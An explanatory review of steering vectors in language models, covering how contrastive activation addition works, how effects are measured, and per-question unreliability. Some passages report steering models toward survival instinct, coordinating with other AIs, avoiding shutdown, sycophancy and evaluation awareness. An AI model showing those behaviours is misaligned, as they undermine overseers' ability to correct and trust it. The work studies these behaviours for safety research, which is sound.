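# Steering vectors: does the evidence for their reliability lag behind their use?

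## What a steering vector is and how its effect is measured

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's activations while the model runs, to make some behaviour more or less likely. Activations are the numbers the model computes at each layer for each piece of text. With a suitable vector, a chatbot will agree with its users more often, or refuse more of their requests, without any change to its prompt or its weights (the numbers set during training). The wider field is called activation engineering or representation engineering.

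Steering vectors are appealing largely for practical reasons. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning, which changes the weights by further training, took ten minutes on two. Users can also turn a vector's effect up or down, which is difficult with a written instruction. It is harder to tell how reliably steering produces the behaviour they want, partly because researchers have meant different things by success.

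### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. In Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta chatbot used in much of the steering research, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, which update it with information from the rest of the text. After the last layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the software picks a token and adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats.

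Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. At any depth, the model therefore holds the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Layers pass information to one another through it, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. This is why an intervention as crude as adding a vector can work. A vector that a researcher adds after layer 13 has the same form as a layer's output, and layer 14 receives it along with everything else in the stream.

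### Building a vector from contrastive pairs

Panickssery and colleagues introduced the widely used recipe, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA). It starts from contrastive pairs, pairs of texts that differ in the target behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives an example from a dataset on short-sightedness, a question that offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, as options A and B. The researcher makes two copies of the question, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient answer. The model processes both copies, and the researcher records the residual stream for each at one chosen layer, at the position of the answer letter. The researcher then subtracts the patient copy's record from the impatient copy's.

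Since the copies are identical up to the last letter, the subtraction should cancel whatever the topic and the wording contribute. It does not cancel the difference between the letters themselves. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore randomised which letter stood for the behaviour, so that the contribution of "A" as against "B" would average out over the dataset. The steering vector is the average of the differences over all pairs:

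$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(x_i, y_i^+) - a_L(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

Here $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$, $x_i$ is the $i$-th question, $y_i^+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_i^-$ is the answer that does not. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so subtracting the mean activation without the behaviour from the mean activation with it gives the same vector. Such a vector is therefore usually called a difference in means.

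To steer, the researcher multiplies the vector by a number $\lambda$, the steering strength, and adds the product to the residual stream at layer $L$ while the model is answering some new prompt:

$$a \mapsto a + \lambda v$$

A negative strength pushes towards the opposite behaviour. An invented example with two numbers per activation, in place of 4,096, shows the arithmetic.

| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
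|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 4) | (1, 3) | (3, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 2) | (2, 3) | (3, −1) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Mean | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is (2, 1). If a new prompt produces the activation (1, 2), steering at strength 1 moves it to (3, 3), strength 2 to (5, 4), and strength −1 to (−1, 1). No single pair has the difference (2, 1), and in pair 2 the second number falls, whereas adding the vector raises it. The vector is a good summary of the pairs only if the model represents the behaviour as roughly one direction, which is an assumption.

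### Layer, position and strength

The formula doesn't specify which layer to steer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer at strengths of 1 and −1 and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. Many users have since picked a layer near the middle, but this can fail completely. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered two small models, Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, at the middle layer and saw no effect on either. Steering at a layer he had predicted with a diagnostic that takes little compute did redirect their output. A given behaviour may not have a single best layer. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs a miniature model with two layers and four possible inputs, in which two inputs respond best at the first layer and two at the second, and steering any of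 them at the wrong layer works against the target behaviour. This shows only that such a case is possible, but it applies to CAA vectors in particular. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) notes that some recent work avoids the choice by steering several layers at once, or all of them.

Token position matters both when recording activations and when adding the vector. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that recording at a fixed position often captured padding or an end-of-text marker instead of the answer, and switched to recording at the closing bracket after the answer letter. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) doesn't use answer letters. It asks the model 20 questions under five system prompts (standing instructions) encouraging the behaviour and five discouraging it, and averages the activations over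 all the tokens of each response. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues added it only at the last position.

Steering that is too weak has no visible effect, and steering that is too strong ruins the text. Panickssery and colleagues restricted their range of multipliers after both human readers and GPT-4 judged that larger ones degraded the writing. Strengths from different studies can't be compared directly, because the size of the change depends on the vector's length as well as the multiplier, and the residual stream grows steeply in size from layer to layer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) therefore states strength as a percentage of the residual stream's median length at each layer. It tested 4, 8 and 12 percent on various groups of layers, and kept the setting with the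 largest effect among those that lowered the model's accuracy on a question-answering test by no more than five points.

Tuning the steering strength on the same prompts used to score a method inflates its score. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *AXBENCH*, a large comparison of steering methods, by choosing the strength on one half of their test instructions and scoring on the other half. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, chose one strength per method on the full set of English test prompts, and acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic.

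### Other sources of vectors

Difference in means is the simplest way to get a direction, but there are others. One is to take the first principal component, the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Wu and colleagues compute it from the examples that show the behaviour, while *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) computes it from the differences within pairs, so "first principal component" can refer to two different vectors. Another is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that distinguishes activations with the behaviour from activations without it, and use its weights as the steering vector.

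None of these procedures checks what the vector does to the model's output. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which models themselves learn, does. One starts with an arbitrary vector $w$, adds it to the activations, and adjusts it repeatedly so that the model assigns a higher probability to example responses that show the behaviour. In symbols, training looks for the $w$ that maximises

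$$\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\ h + w)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the example response, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it and $h$ is the activation. The model's own weights stay fixed. The catalogue has grown well beyond this: Yang and colleagues compare 23 methods, four of them prompting or fine-tuning baselines, and some of the newer ones use a second neural network that produces a vector from a written description of the target.

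Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) supply vectors in bulk, without labelled examples. An SAE is a small network that learns to take an activation $x$ apart and put it together again:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The intermediate list $z$ is much longer than $x$, but training keeps nearly all of its entries at zero for any given text. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear one. Each entry, or component, of $z$ has its own column in $W_{dec}$, which is a direction in the model's activations, and researchers use that column as a steering vector. They usually label each component by looking at the texts that activate it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extracted such components from Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and in Anthropic's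 *Golden Gate Claude* demonstration, turning it up made the model's answers revolve around the bridge. But a well-labelled component does not necessarily steer well. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes components that mainly track what is in the input from components that mainly affect the output, and attributes earlier disappointing results to a failure to separate the two.

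### Two ways of measuring the effect

Where the test is a multiple-choice question, the natural measure is the logit difference, the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer:

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

The effect of steering on a question is $m$ with the vector minus $m$ without it. Tan and colleagues also fit a line to the average of $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and call its slope steerability. In the invented example, suppose the remaining layers computed $m$ as twice the first number minus the second. The activation (1, 2) gives $m = 0$. Steering at strength 1 changes the activation to (3, 3), which gives $m = 3$. Because this rule is linear, the same steering would add 3 to $m$ from any starting activation. The later layers of a real model are not linear, so the same vector can have a large effect on one question,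 none on another, and the opposite of the intended effect on a third.

The logit difference is precise and needs no human or machine to interpret an answer, but it can change without affecting what a user sees. Counting only the two answers, a rise from −1 to 2 takes the probability of the target answer from 27 to 88 percent, while an equal rise from −8 to −5 leaves it under 1 percent. The measure also ignores every other token, so it would not show whether steering had made both answers unlikely. A model's choice between lettered options can also differ from what it writes when no options are given. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards accepting changes to itself and asked whether it authorised a more formal tone. Given options A and B, it chose to authorise the change. Without the options,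 the steered model replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

The other common measure looks at written answers and relies on a model judge, a language model that scores the text. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for how much of the behaviour they showed. Such a rating says nothing about whether the answer is otherwise any good, and Wu and colleagues accordingly ask for three ratings from 0 to 2: how well the text expresses the target concept ($C$), whether it responds to the instruction ($I$), and how fluent it is ($F$). They combine these in a harmonic mean,

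$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

which counts as zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a fluent text that is full of the concept and has nothing to do with the instruction gets nothing.

A judge scores only the text that the model happened to produce. Pres and colleagues steered the same Llama model towards short-sightedness and had it complete a sentence about getting a car now or a better one in a year. It wrote that it would wait, so the steering seemed to have failed. But "latter", which leads to waiting, and "immediate", which does not, each had a probability of 0.39 as the next word, so another run could easily have gone the other way. Panickssery and colleagues also warn that GPT-4's scores can shift with the wording of the scoring prompt and may differ systematically from human ones, although the GPT-4 ratings they checked by hand agreed well with their own.

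### What "steering works" can mean

With either measure, saying that steering works can mean that the vector moves the behaviour in the intended direction on average, that it does so on every input, that it does so in new settings, or that it does better than a baseline, meaning a simpler or more established method. A vector that works on every input must also work on average, but otherwise none of these claims follows from the others.

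An average gain of 1 in logit difference could mean that every question gained 1, or that 60 percent gained 3 and the other 40 percent lost 2. Inputs that move the wrong way are called anti-steerable, and finding them requires reporting results for each input. Braun, for instance, gives the share of questions on which the effect is negative.

A test is in distribution if its prompts are of the same kind as those used to build the vector. Braun builds each vector from 250 questions and tests it on 500 others from the same dataset, which rules out memorised examples but keeps the format and topic the same. A test is out of distribution if the prompts or the setting differ. Tan and colleagues insert instructions for or against the behaviour into the prompt, and Yang and colleagues test vectors built on English text in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. How well Yang's vectors transfer depends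 on the measure. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the difference-in-means vectors raised the concept rating by 0.31 points (out of 2) both in English and in the other languages. But fluency fell by 0.58 in the other languages, compared with 0.26 in English, and the answers also strayed further from the instructions.

Whether a steering vector outperforms a baseline depends on which baseline is used. The weakest is the same model without steering. Another is a vector that is random or unrelated to the behaviour, which shows the effect any vector of that size would have. Yang and colleagues make one by shuffling the examples before they take the difference in means. The most demanding baseline is what a user would otherwise do, such as fine-tuning the model or just prompting it. Panickssery and colleagues found that, on Llama 2 13B Chat, their vector for short-sightedness raised the average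 probability of the short-sighted answer from 0.49 to 0.66. A system prompt asking for that behaviour raised it to 0.81 by itself, and to 0.94 together with the vector. So the vector added to the prompt's effect on average, but was less effective than the prompt when used alone.

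## How steering spread, and what evidence it rested on

Five works from May 2022 to December 2023 established how to steer a language model. Their main steering results came from models of at most 13 billion parameters. The effects ranged from very large to barely measurable, depending on the researchers' metric and baseline.

### One vector per sentence

Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) introduced the term "steering vectors" in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They tested whether adding a vector could make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write any sentence they chose. They used the 12-layer version with 117 million parameters and trained a separate vector for each target sentence by gradient descent.

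They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share and gives 100 for identical texts. Adding the vector at layer 6 gave a score of 100 when they added it at every token and 99.8 when they added it only at the first. Adding it before the first layer gave 34, and adding it just before the output gave 6.7. These scores have no error bars, but they repeated the search from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences from books, and all eight searches succeeded for 63 of the sentences.

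The same paper's second experiment, on Yelp reviews, came closer to finding a vector that changes a behaviour, rather than one that encodes a single sentence. The researchers trained vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences, took the difference between the two means, and added it to the vector of a new sentence. This changed the sentiment about as well as some earlier models designed for that task, though other methods with more training data had reported much better results on a different test set. The output was also sensitive to the strength of the added vector. At strength 1, "the taste is excellent!" stayed the same. At 1.5 it became repetitions of "bitter", and the model wrote that the taste was unpleasant only at 2.

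### Two prompts and a subtraction

In the first half of 2023, Alex Turner and four collaborators described a method that needed much less computation, and no training or labelled data, on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. They ran the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the activations at the first few positions of a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model produced a declaration of love. They also reported that they searched for an hour without finding a vector that made the model write in French, and that "Anger" minus "Calm" worked while almost the same pair in lower case had little effect.

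In August they turned the post into a paper, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). The forum announcement, *ActAdd*, describes it as the earlier work with "a few systematic tests" added. In the most striking test, they took the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", added a vector for weddings, and generated 200 continuations of 40 tokens each. They then counted how many contained at least one of nine wedding-related words. More than 90 percent did when the vector was added at the best layer, compared with about 2 percent without steering.

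The researchers gave no error bars, but with 200 samples the standard error of a rate near 90 percent is only about two percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. But the test covered only one prompt, one topic and one random seed, and the researchers chose the best of 48 layers using the same kind of continuations they used to compute the score. They disclosed that they picked the most compelling of three continuations for their printed examples and left out one of twelve vectors because its results were unimpressive.

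Two other tests were broader. In one, which used 300,000 web documents, half of them mentioning weddings, the vector improved the model's predictions of wedding-related text without worsening its predictions of the rest. In the other, the vector had a negligible effect on the model's answers to nearly 30,000 factual test items.

A later version of the paper by Turner and colleagues added a comparison with other methods on a sentiment task, using Meta's OPT model. At turning positive text negative, steering scored 0.43 for success, compared with 0.18 for the unsteered model and 0.31 for prompting. PREADD, a method that intervenes when the model chooses its next word, scored 0.63, but its output was far less fluent. Gavin Leech, a co-author, lists the paper as a preprint.

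### Two papers on truthfulness

Meanwhile, two other groups were testing steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, published in June 2023, Li, Patel and colleagues steered single attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. They trained a probe on each head of Meta's LLaMA-7B to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. They then shifted each selected head's output along the difference between its mean output for true answers and its mean output for false ones.

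Since a model can score perfectly on truthfulness by always replying "I have no comment", their main score combines truthfulness with informativeness, as judged by two fine-tuned GPT-3 models. The abstract highlights the result for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, which went from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The comparison with other methods, on the original LLaMA-7B, was less flattering:

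| Method | True and informative (%) | Multiple-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1 | 24.2 |
| Steering | 43.5 | 25.9 |
| Example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 32.5 |
| Examples and steering | 51.4 | 32.5 |

These are averages over three runs, with standard deviations in an appendix. Steering beat fine-tuning but did worse than a prompt with example answers, so one of the founding papers already contained an unfavourable comparison with prompting. On multiple-choice questions, steering made almost no difference.

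Li and colleagues also ran two checks that favour the method. First, they shifted the heads in random directions, tuning the strength separately. The main score rose only from 30.5 to 31.2 percent, while the truthful directions raised it to 42.3 in the same comparison. This rules out the possibility that any push of that size would have helped. Second, they applied the vectors unchanged to three other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 51.3 percent on Natural Questions, from 89.6 to 91.1 on TriviaQA, and from 35.7 to 40.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

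In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) published a much more ambitious paper, *Representation Engineering*, which presented reading and changing a model's activations as a general approach to AI safety, with experiments on honesty, power-seeking, emotion, bias and other topics. They reported raising Llama 2 13B Chat's score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA from 35.9 to 54.0 percent, which they described as the best result to date. This gain came from what they call contrast vectors, not from a fixed steering vector. The model processes every new question under two instructions, one to answer truthfully and one to answer untruthfully, and the difference in activations becomes the vector for that question alone. This takes more than three times the usual computation.

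With a fixed vector, the 13B model reached 42.4 percent, and the 7B model went from 31.0 to 34.1. The comparison has no error bars. The researchers say that telling the models to be more truthful didn't help. But when they prompted the 13B model to describe in words how truthful each answer was, and scored it on those descriptions, it reached 50.3 percent without steering, well above its score with the fixed vector. The same approach barely helped the 7B model.

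Zou and colleagues also provided some of the early evidence for difference in means. They compared several ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is, again on the 13B model. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, gave the direction that best distinguished pleasant scenarios from unpleasant ones, but adding that direction to the activations changed the text little or not at all. A direction can therefore detect a concept very well and still be of little use for steering. Difference in means performed best overall across their tests.

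### Seven behaviours on Llama 2

The paper on Contrastive Activation Addition followed in December 2023. Although Turner co-authored both papers, Panickssery and colleagues wrote that the method from the forum post didn't work consistently across behaviours and was sensitive to the prompt. To address this, they averaged over hundreds of contrastive pairs instead of relying on one. The paper appeared at ACL in 2024 with Panickssery listed as Rimsky, so citations use both names.

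They tested seven behaviours, with 50 new multiple-choice questions for each. The table gives the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, with and without a system prompt to elicit it, and with and without the vector at strength 1.

| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt only | Vector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
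| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Short-sightedness | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with the user) | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The vector did better than the prompt on four of seven behaviours, and the two together did best on five. For sycophancy, the vector moved the average slightly in the wrong direction. The scores have no error bars, but an average of 50 probabilities can have a standard error of up to 0.07, so the vector's narrow leads on coordination and corrigibility may be chance. Its lead on hallucination is too large to be chance, but the prompt had almost no effect there, and the researchers acknowledge that more work might have produced better prompts.

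Panickssery and colleagues also compared steering with fine-tuning on the 7B model, using GPT-4 to rate written answers to 50 prompts per behaviour. Fine-tuning alone produced more of the target behaviour than the vector alone for five of the seven behaviours. For survival instinct, the rating rose from 4.75 to 8.86 with fine-tuning and to 5.66 with the vector. For sycophancy, fine-tuning on sycophantic multiple-choice answers lowered the rating of written answers from 0.58 to 0, while the vector raised it to 1.26. For three behaviours, the vector could push a fine-tuned model further in both directions. The researchers hadn't optimised the fine-tuning, and they note that a better version would leave less for steering to add.

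The side effects were modest. On MMLU questions reduced to two options, the average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with steering, depending on the vector.

### Turner's forecast

With these results available, a LessWrong user asked in the thread *What's the theory of impact for activation vectors* how such vectors were supposed to make AI safer. Turner replied, "If results bear out, I think activation vectors will become best practice." He compared them to KV-caching, which nearly everyone uses to speed up text generation. He said there was good evidence of significant improvements in truthfulness, hallucination, sycophancy, power-seeking and short-sightedness, and that the benefits added to those of prompting and fine-tuning. He expected steering vectors to give better, though not perfect, control.

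The published results supported some of these claims better than others. Adding a vector to a prompt helped with hallucination and short-sightedness on Llama 2. In the 13B test, the sycophancy vector lowered average sycophancy whether researchers added or subtracted it, so it could not increase the behaviour. Steering improved consistently on fine-tuning alone for only three of the seven behaviours. The largest gain in multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA came from contrast vectors that the model has to compute afresh for each question.

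Two others in the thread were less convinced. One said that training on human feedback, when done well, already gives good average behaviour, so a new method has to need less data or generalise better to unfamiliar situations, and asked which of these Turner was predicting. Another thought steering could serve as a main alignment method only in an "easy-mode world", where an AI of roughly human ability that behaves fairly well in the situations used to build it is good enough to help make the next one. A third person was more hopeful, because training changes a network in many unknown ways, while adding one vector might be like flipping a single switch in a program if researchers can find directions that each represent only one thing.

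### Papers and software

There seems to be no published count of steering papers per year and no agreed figure for citations, so the evidence of growth is indirect. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey from February 2025, cites more than 250 works, though many are on interpretability in general. In June 2025, Braun described steering vectors as especially prominent within activation engineering. In October, *SteerVLM* extended steering to models that handle images as well as text. By February 2026, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* could cite separate papers on steering models to follow instructions, on avoiding side effects, and on vectors that adapt to the input. Both *SteerVLM* and *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* cite the preprint by Turner's group.

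Steering was easy to take up because all five founding works came with public code. Turner and colleagues also provided a notebook that anyone could run in a browser, and Li and colleagues released a copy of Llama 2 7B with the steering built in. Dedicated software followed, such as repeng, an open-source package for making steering vectors. Wu and colleagues published the trained sets of directions from their AXBENCH comparison, so other researchers can test the same vectors without recomputing them.

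The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has built vLLM-Lens, an add-on that brings steering, probes and similar techniques to vLLM, a popular program for running language models at high speed. Its developers found it 8 to 44 times as fast as existing tools on a single graphics processor, but said a planned version of one competitor would close the gap. Such tools show that researchers want to use steering, but not how many people use it or for what.

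### Three senses of "standard"

Steering has become a standard research tool, though it isn't standard everywhere. Some researchers study steering itself, while others use it just to test whether a direction in a model's activations affects the model's behaviour. For that test, a vector doesn't have to work better than a prompt, because a prompt doesn't test the direction.

Steering is also used in safety assessments, though there is much less public information about this. Anthropic uses it in some of the assessments it publishes with its frontier models, including Claude Mythos, where it is a small part of the testing.

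There is no public evidence up to late 2026 that any major AI company relies on steering to control its deployed products. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* was a demonstration. Google DeepMind tried steering vectors on Gemini 1.5 with production use in mind, but ended the project when the vectors no longer beat simpler methods. In 2025 Braun attributed the limited adoption in real applications to inconsistent effects and poor generalisation. Access is another obstacle. Turner and colleagues point out that steering requires a model's internal activations, which companies generally don't expose to customers who use a model over the internet.

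Steering could spread without outsiders noticing. Each layer of a model already adds constants, called bias terms, to its activations, and Li and colleagues showed that one can fold their intervention into these terms without adding computation when the model runs. Anyone with a copy of an open model can do the same before building a product on it.

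## Forty behaviours tested one input at a time

The papers that established steering mostly reported averages over a set of questions or prompts. In July 2024, seven months after the CAA paper, Tan and colleagues released the first large study of how the method performs on each question separately, which they presented later that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In several of their 40 datasets, the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half the questions. They also found that a vector that works well on average usually still works when the prompt changes.

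### Datasets, models and settings

Most of the questions come from Model-Written Evaluations, a public collection of questions written by a language model, with 1,000 for each of more than 100 behaviours and opinions. Tan and colleagues picked three datasets at random from each of the collection's persona categories and added the datasets on AI risk, sycophancy and truthfulness from the CAA paper. The resulting 40 datasets cover topics including politics, religion, personality, self-knowledge and the wish to avoid shutdown. A typical question presents a statement and asks whether the model would say it, with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B in random order, while other datasets offer two full answers.

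They used 40 percent of each dataset to build the vector, 10 percent to choose settings and 50 percent for testing. For a dataset of 1,000 questions, that leaves 500 test questions, compared with 50 per behaviour in the CAA paper. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, an Alibaba model with a different architecture and training data.

Steering at the wrong layer could produce a weak result, so the researchers tried every layer and settled on layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen. They repeated the search on the datasets that responded worst, and the best layer was the same for almost all of them. Some individual questions might still have responded better at a different layer. The researchers also confirmed that A and B were consistently the two highest-scoring tokens, so the logit difference between them captures the model's main choice.

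### How an average can hide failures

The seven strengths $\lambda_i$ behind each steerability score run from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, so they add up to zero and their squares add up to 7. The usual least-squares formula for the slope of the logit difference $m$ then reduces to

$$s = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} \lambda_i\, m(\lambda_i)$$

One can calculate this for a single question or for the average of $m$ over a whole dataset. Because the formula only multiplies by constants and adds, the dataset's steerability is exactly the mean of the steerabilities of its questions. In this invented example, four questions respond linearly:

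| Question | $m$ at strength −1 | $m$ at 0 | $m$ at 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | −5 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Mean | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Questions 3 and 4 in the bottom row are anti-steerable, even though the row looks like that of a vector that works well. Without steering, the model gives the target answer (a positive $m$) to questions 3 and 4. At strength 1, it gives the target answer to questions 1, 2 and 3. The vector has changed the model's answer to question 4, but has only made the target answer to question 3 less likely. An anti-steerable input can therefore still end in the target answer. The count of anti-steerable inputs also treats a slope of −0.01 the same as a slope of −2.

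### Results within datasets

For every behaviour, Tan and colleagues found some questions with positive steerability and some with negative. The distribution of questions differed greatly between datasets. In one about accepting a change to a neutral goal, median steerability was high and most questions lay near the median, though the spread was still wide. Datasets with low medians more often had two clusters, as the one on short-sightedness did, and in some datasets one of the clusters was negative. For some behaviours the median was so low that the researchers call them unsteerable. They suggest that the data may have been too scarce or too poor, that the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or that it may represent what people regard as one behaviour as several.

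A share near one half is about what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose a vector only made "A" more likely. Since A is the target answer for half the questions, the vector would help on that half and backfire on the other, and its effects would form two clusters with opposite signs. The answer format was therefore an obvious possible explanation.

### A bias that balancing didn't remove

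Tan and colleagues compared steerability when the target answer was A or B and, where it applied, "Yes" or "No". Steerability often differed greatly between these cases, even though the training questions were evenly split and an unbiased vector should have worked equally well in each. The dataset on accepting a neutral goal was easier to steer when the target was B, while one on self-awareness was easier when it was A. Neither letter was generally easier to steer towards across datasets, but steering towards "Yes" generally worked better than steering towards "No". The letter and the "Yes" or "No" wording accounted for much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

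The researchers call this steerability bias, and it differs from language models' familiar tendency to prefer certain options. Suppose a model adds 2 to the logit of "Yes" whatever the question. Then $m$ is 2 higher at every strength when "Yes" is the target and 2 lower when "No" is, but the slopes don't change, and subtracting a constant corrects the error. With steerability bias, the slopes differ. The slope might be 3 when the target is "Yes" and −1 when it is "No", which gives a respectable average of 1, but subtracting a constant can't correct the difference between them.

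Leaving the letters unbalanced can be much worse. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) found this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, using four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built CAA vectors from questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation, with the options always labelled A, B and C in that order. On new questions with the same lettering, the vectors shifted answers in the intended direction for every test pair. When they reassigned the letters but kept the same vectors, the average shift towards the original letters fell only from 4.63 to between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the original meaning fell to between −0.97 and 2.18. A test with fixed letters would have found no anti-steerable inputs here, largely because the vector was pushing the model towards a letter.

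When Gao and colleagues averaged vectors built under all six ways of lettering the answers, the effect of the original answer symbols weakened in all four models. It remained stronger than the effect of the meaning only in Mistral 7B, where the difference was slight. In Qwen2.5, the meaning had the stronger effect even without this averaging in the fullest version of the test, and on another dataset, about whether actions are bad, OK or good, the meaning had the stronger effect on average across the four models.

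Balancing thus seems to have helped Gao's group more than Tan's, but the two groups measured different things. Gao's group asked whether the average push follows the symbol or the meaning, while Tan's group asked whether the push is equally strong under every symbol. A vector can follow the meaning on average and still work far better when the answer is B. Depth also matters, because Gao's main results come from about three-quarters of the way through each model, while Tan's group steered Llama at layer 13 of 32. When Gao's group gave the vectors the same length at each depth, the meaning slightly outweighed the letters on average halfway through, so the letter effect they found may not explain much of what Tan's group saw.

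### Changing the prompt

The results so far for the 40 datasets are all in distribution. In practice, prompts vary because users write their own messages and developers write their own system prompts. There is also a theoretical reason to test steering vectors on varied prompts. Any smooth function looks linear over a small enough range, so success on one kind of prompt is weak evidence that a single direction represents the behaviour across all prompts.

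Tan and colleagues changed the prompts by adding a short instruction for or against the behaviour. For the dataset on whether the model thinks it is unobserved, one instruction was "You believe you are being watched by humans." In two of the four tests, they built the vector with a neutral system prompt and used it on user messages that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they built the vector with a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and used it on user messages that discouraged the behaviour, or the reverse. The instructions for one dataset appear to be swapped. It tests the belief that AI is not an existential threat, but the encouraging instruction says that AI very likely is one. One such error among 40 datasets can't have affected the overall results much.

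To separate poor transfer from a behaviour that is hard to steer anyway, they defined relative steerability:

$$s_{rel} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

Here $v_A$ is the vector built with prompt setting A, $v_B$ is the vector built with setting B, and $D_B$ is the set of questions asked in setting B. If $v_A$ has a steerability of 0.6 on $D_B$ and $v_B$ has 0.8, the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that $v_A$ steers as well as $v_B$ on those questions, though both may be weak. The ratio is mostly noise when the denominator is close to zero, so the researchers dropped cases with a steerability below 0.25. They also gave all the vectors for a dataset the same length, so that none could score higher just by being longer.

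The main result was favourable, with a rank correlation between steerability in distribution and out of distribution, across datasets and prompt changes, of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A developer can therefore learn a good deal from a quick test on held-out questions of the original kind, and discard vectors that fail it. But a rank correlation only compares orderings, so it would be 1 even if every vector lost half its effect. Steerability was lower on average with the changed prompts, particularly for Qwen.

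These correlations also compare averages over whole datasets, so a vector that moved 40 percent of questions the wrong way under both prompts would count as transferring well. The variance between questions was only slightly lower with the changed prompts, and the researchers think the drop may simply reflect the weaker steering. The change was also mild, since the questions kept their topics and their two lettered options, and the prompts differed by little more than one instruction.

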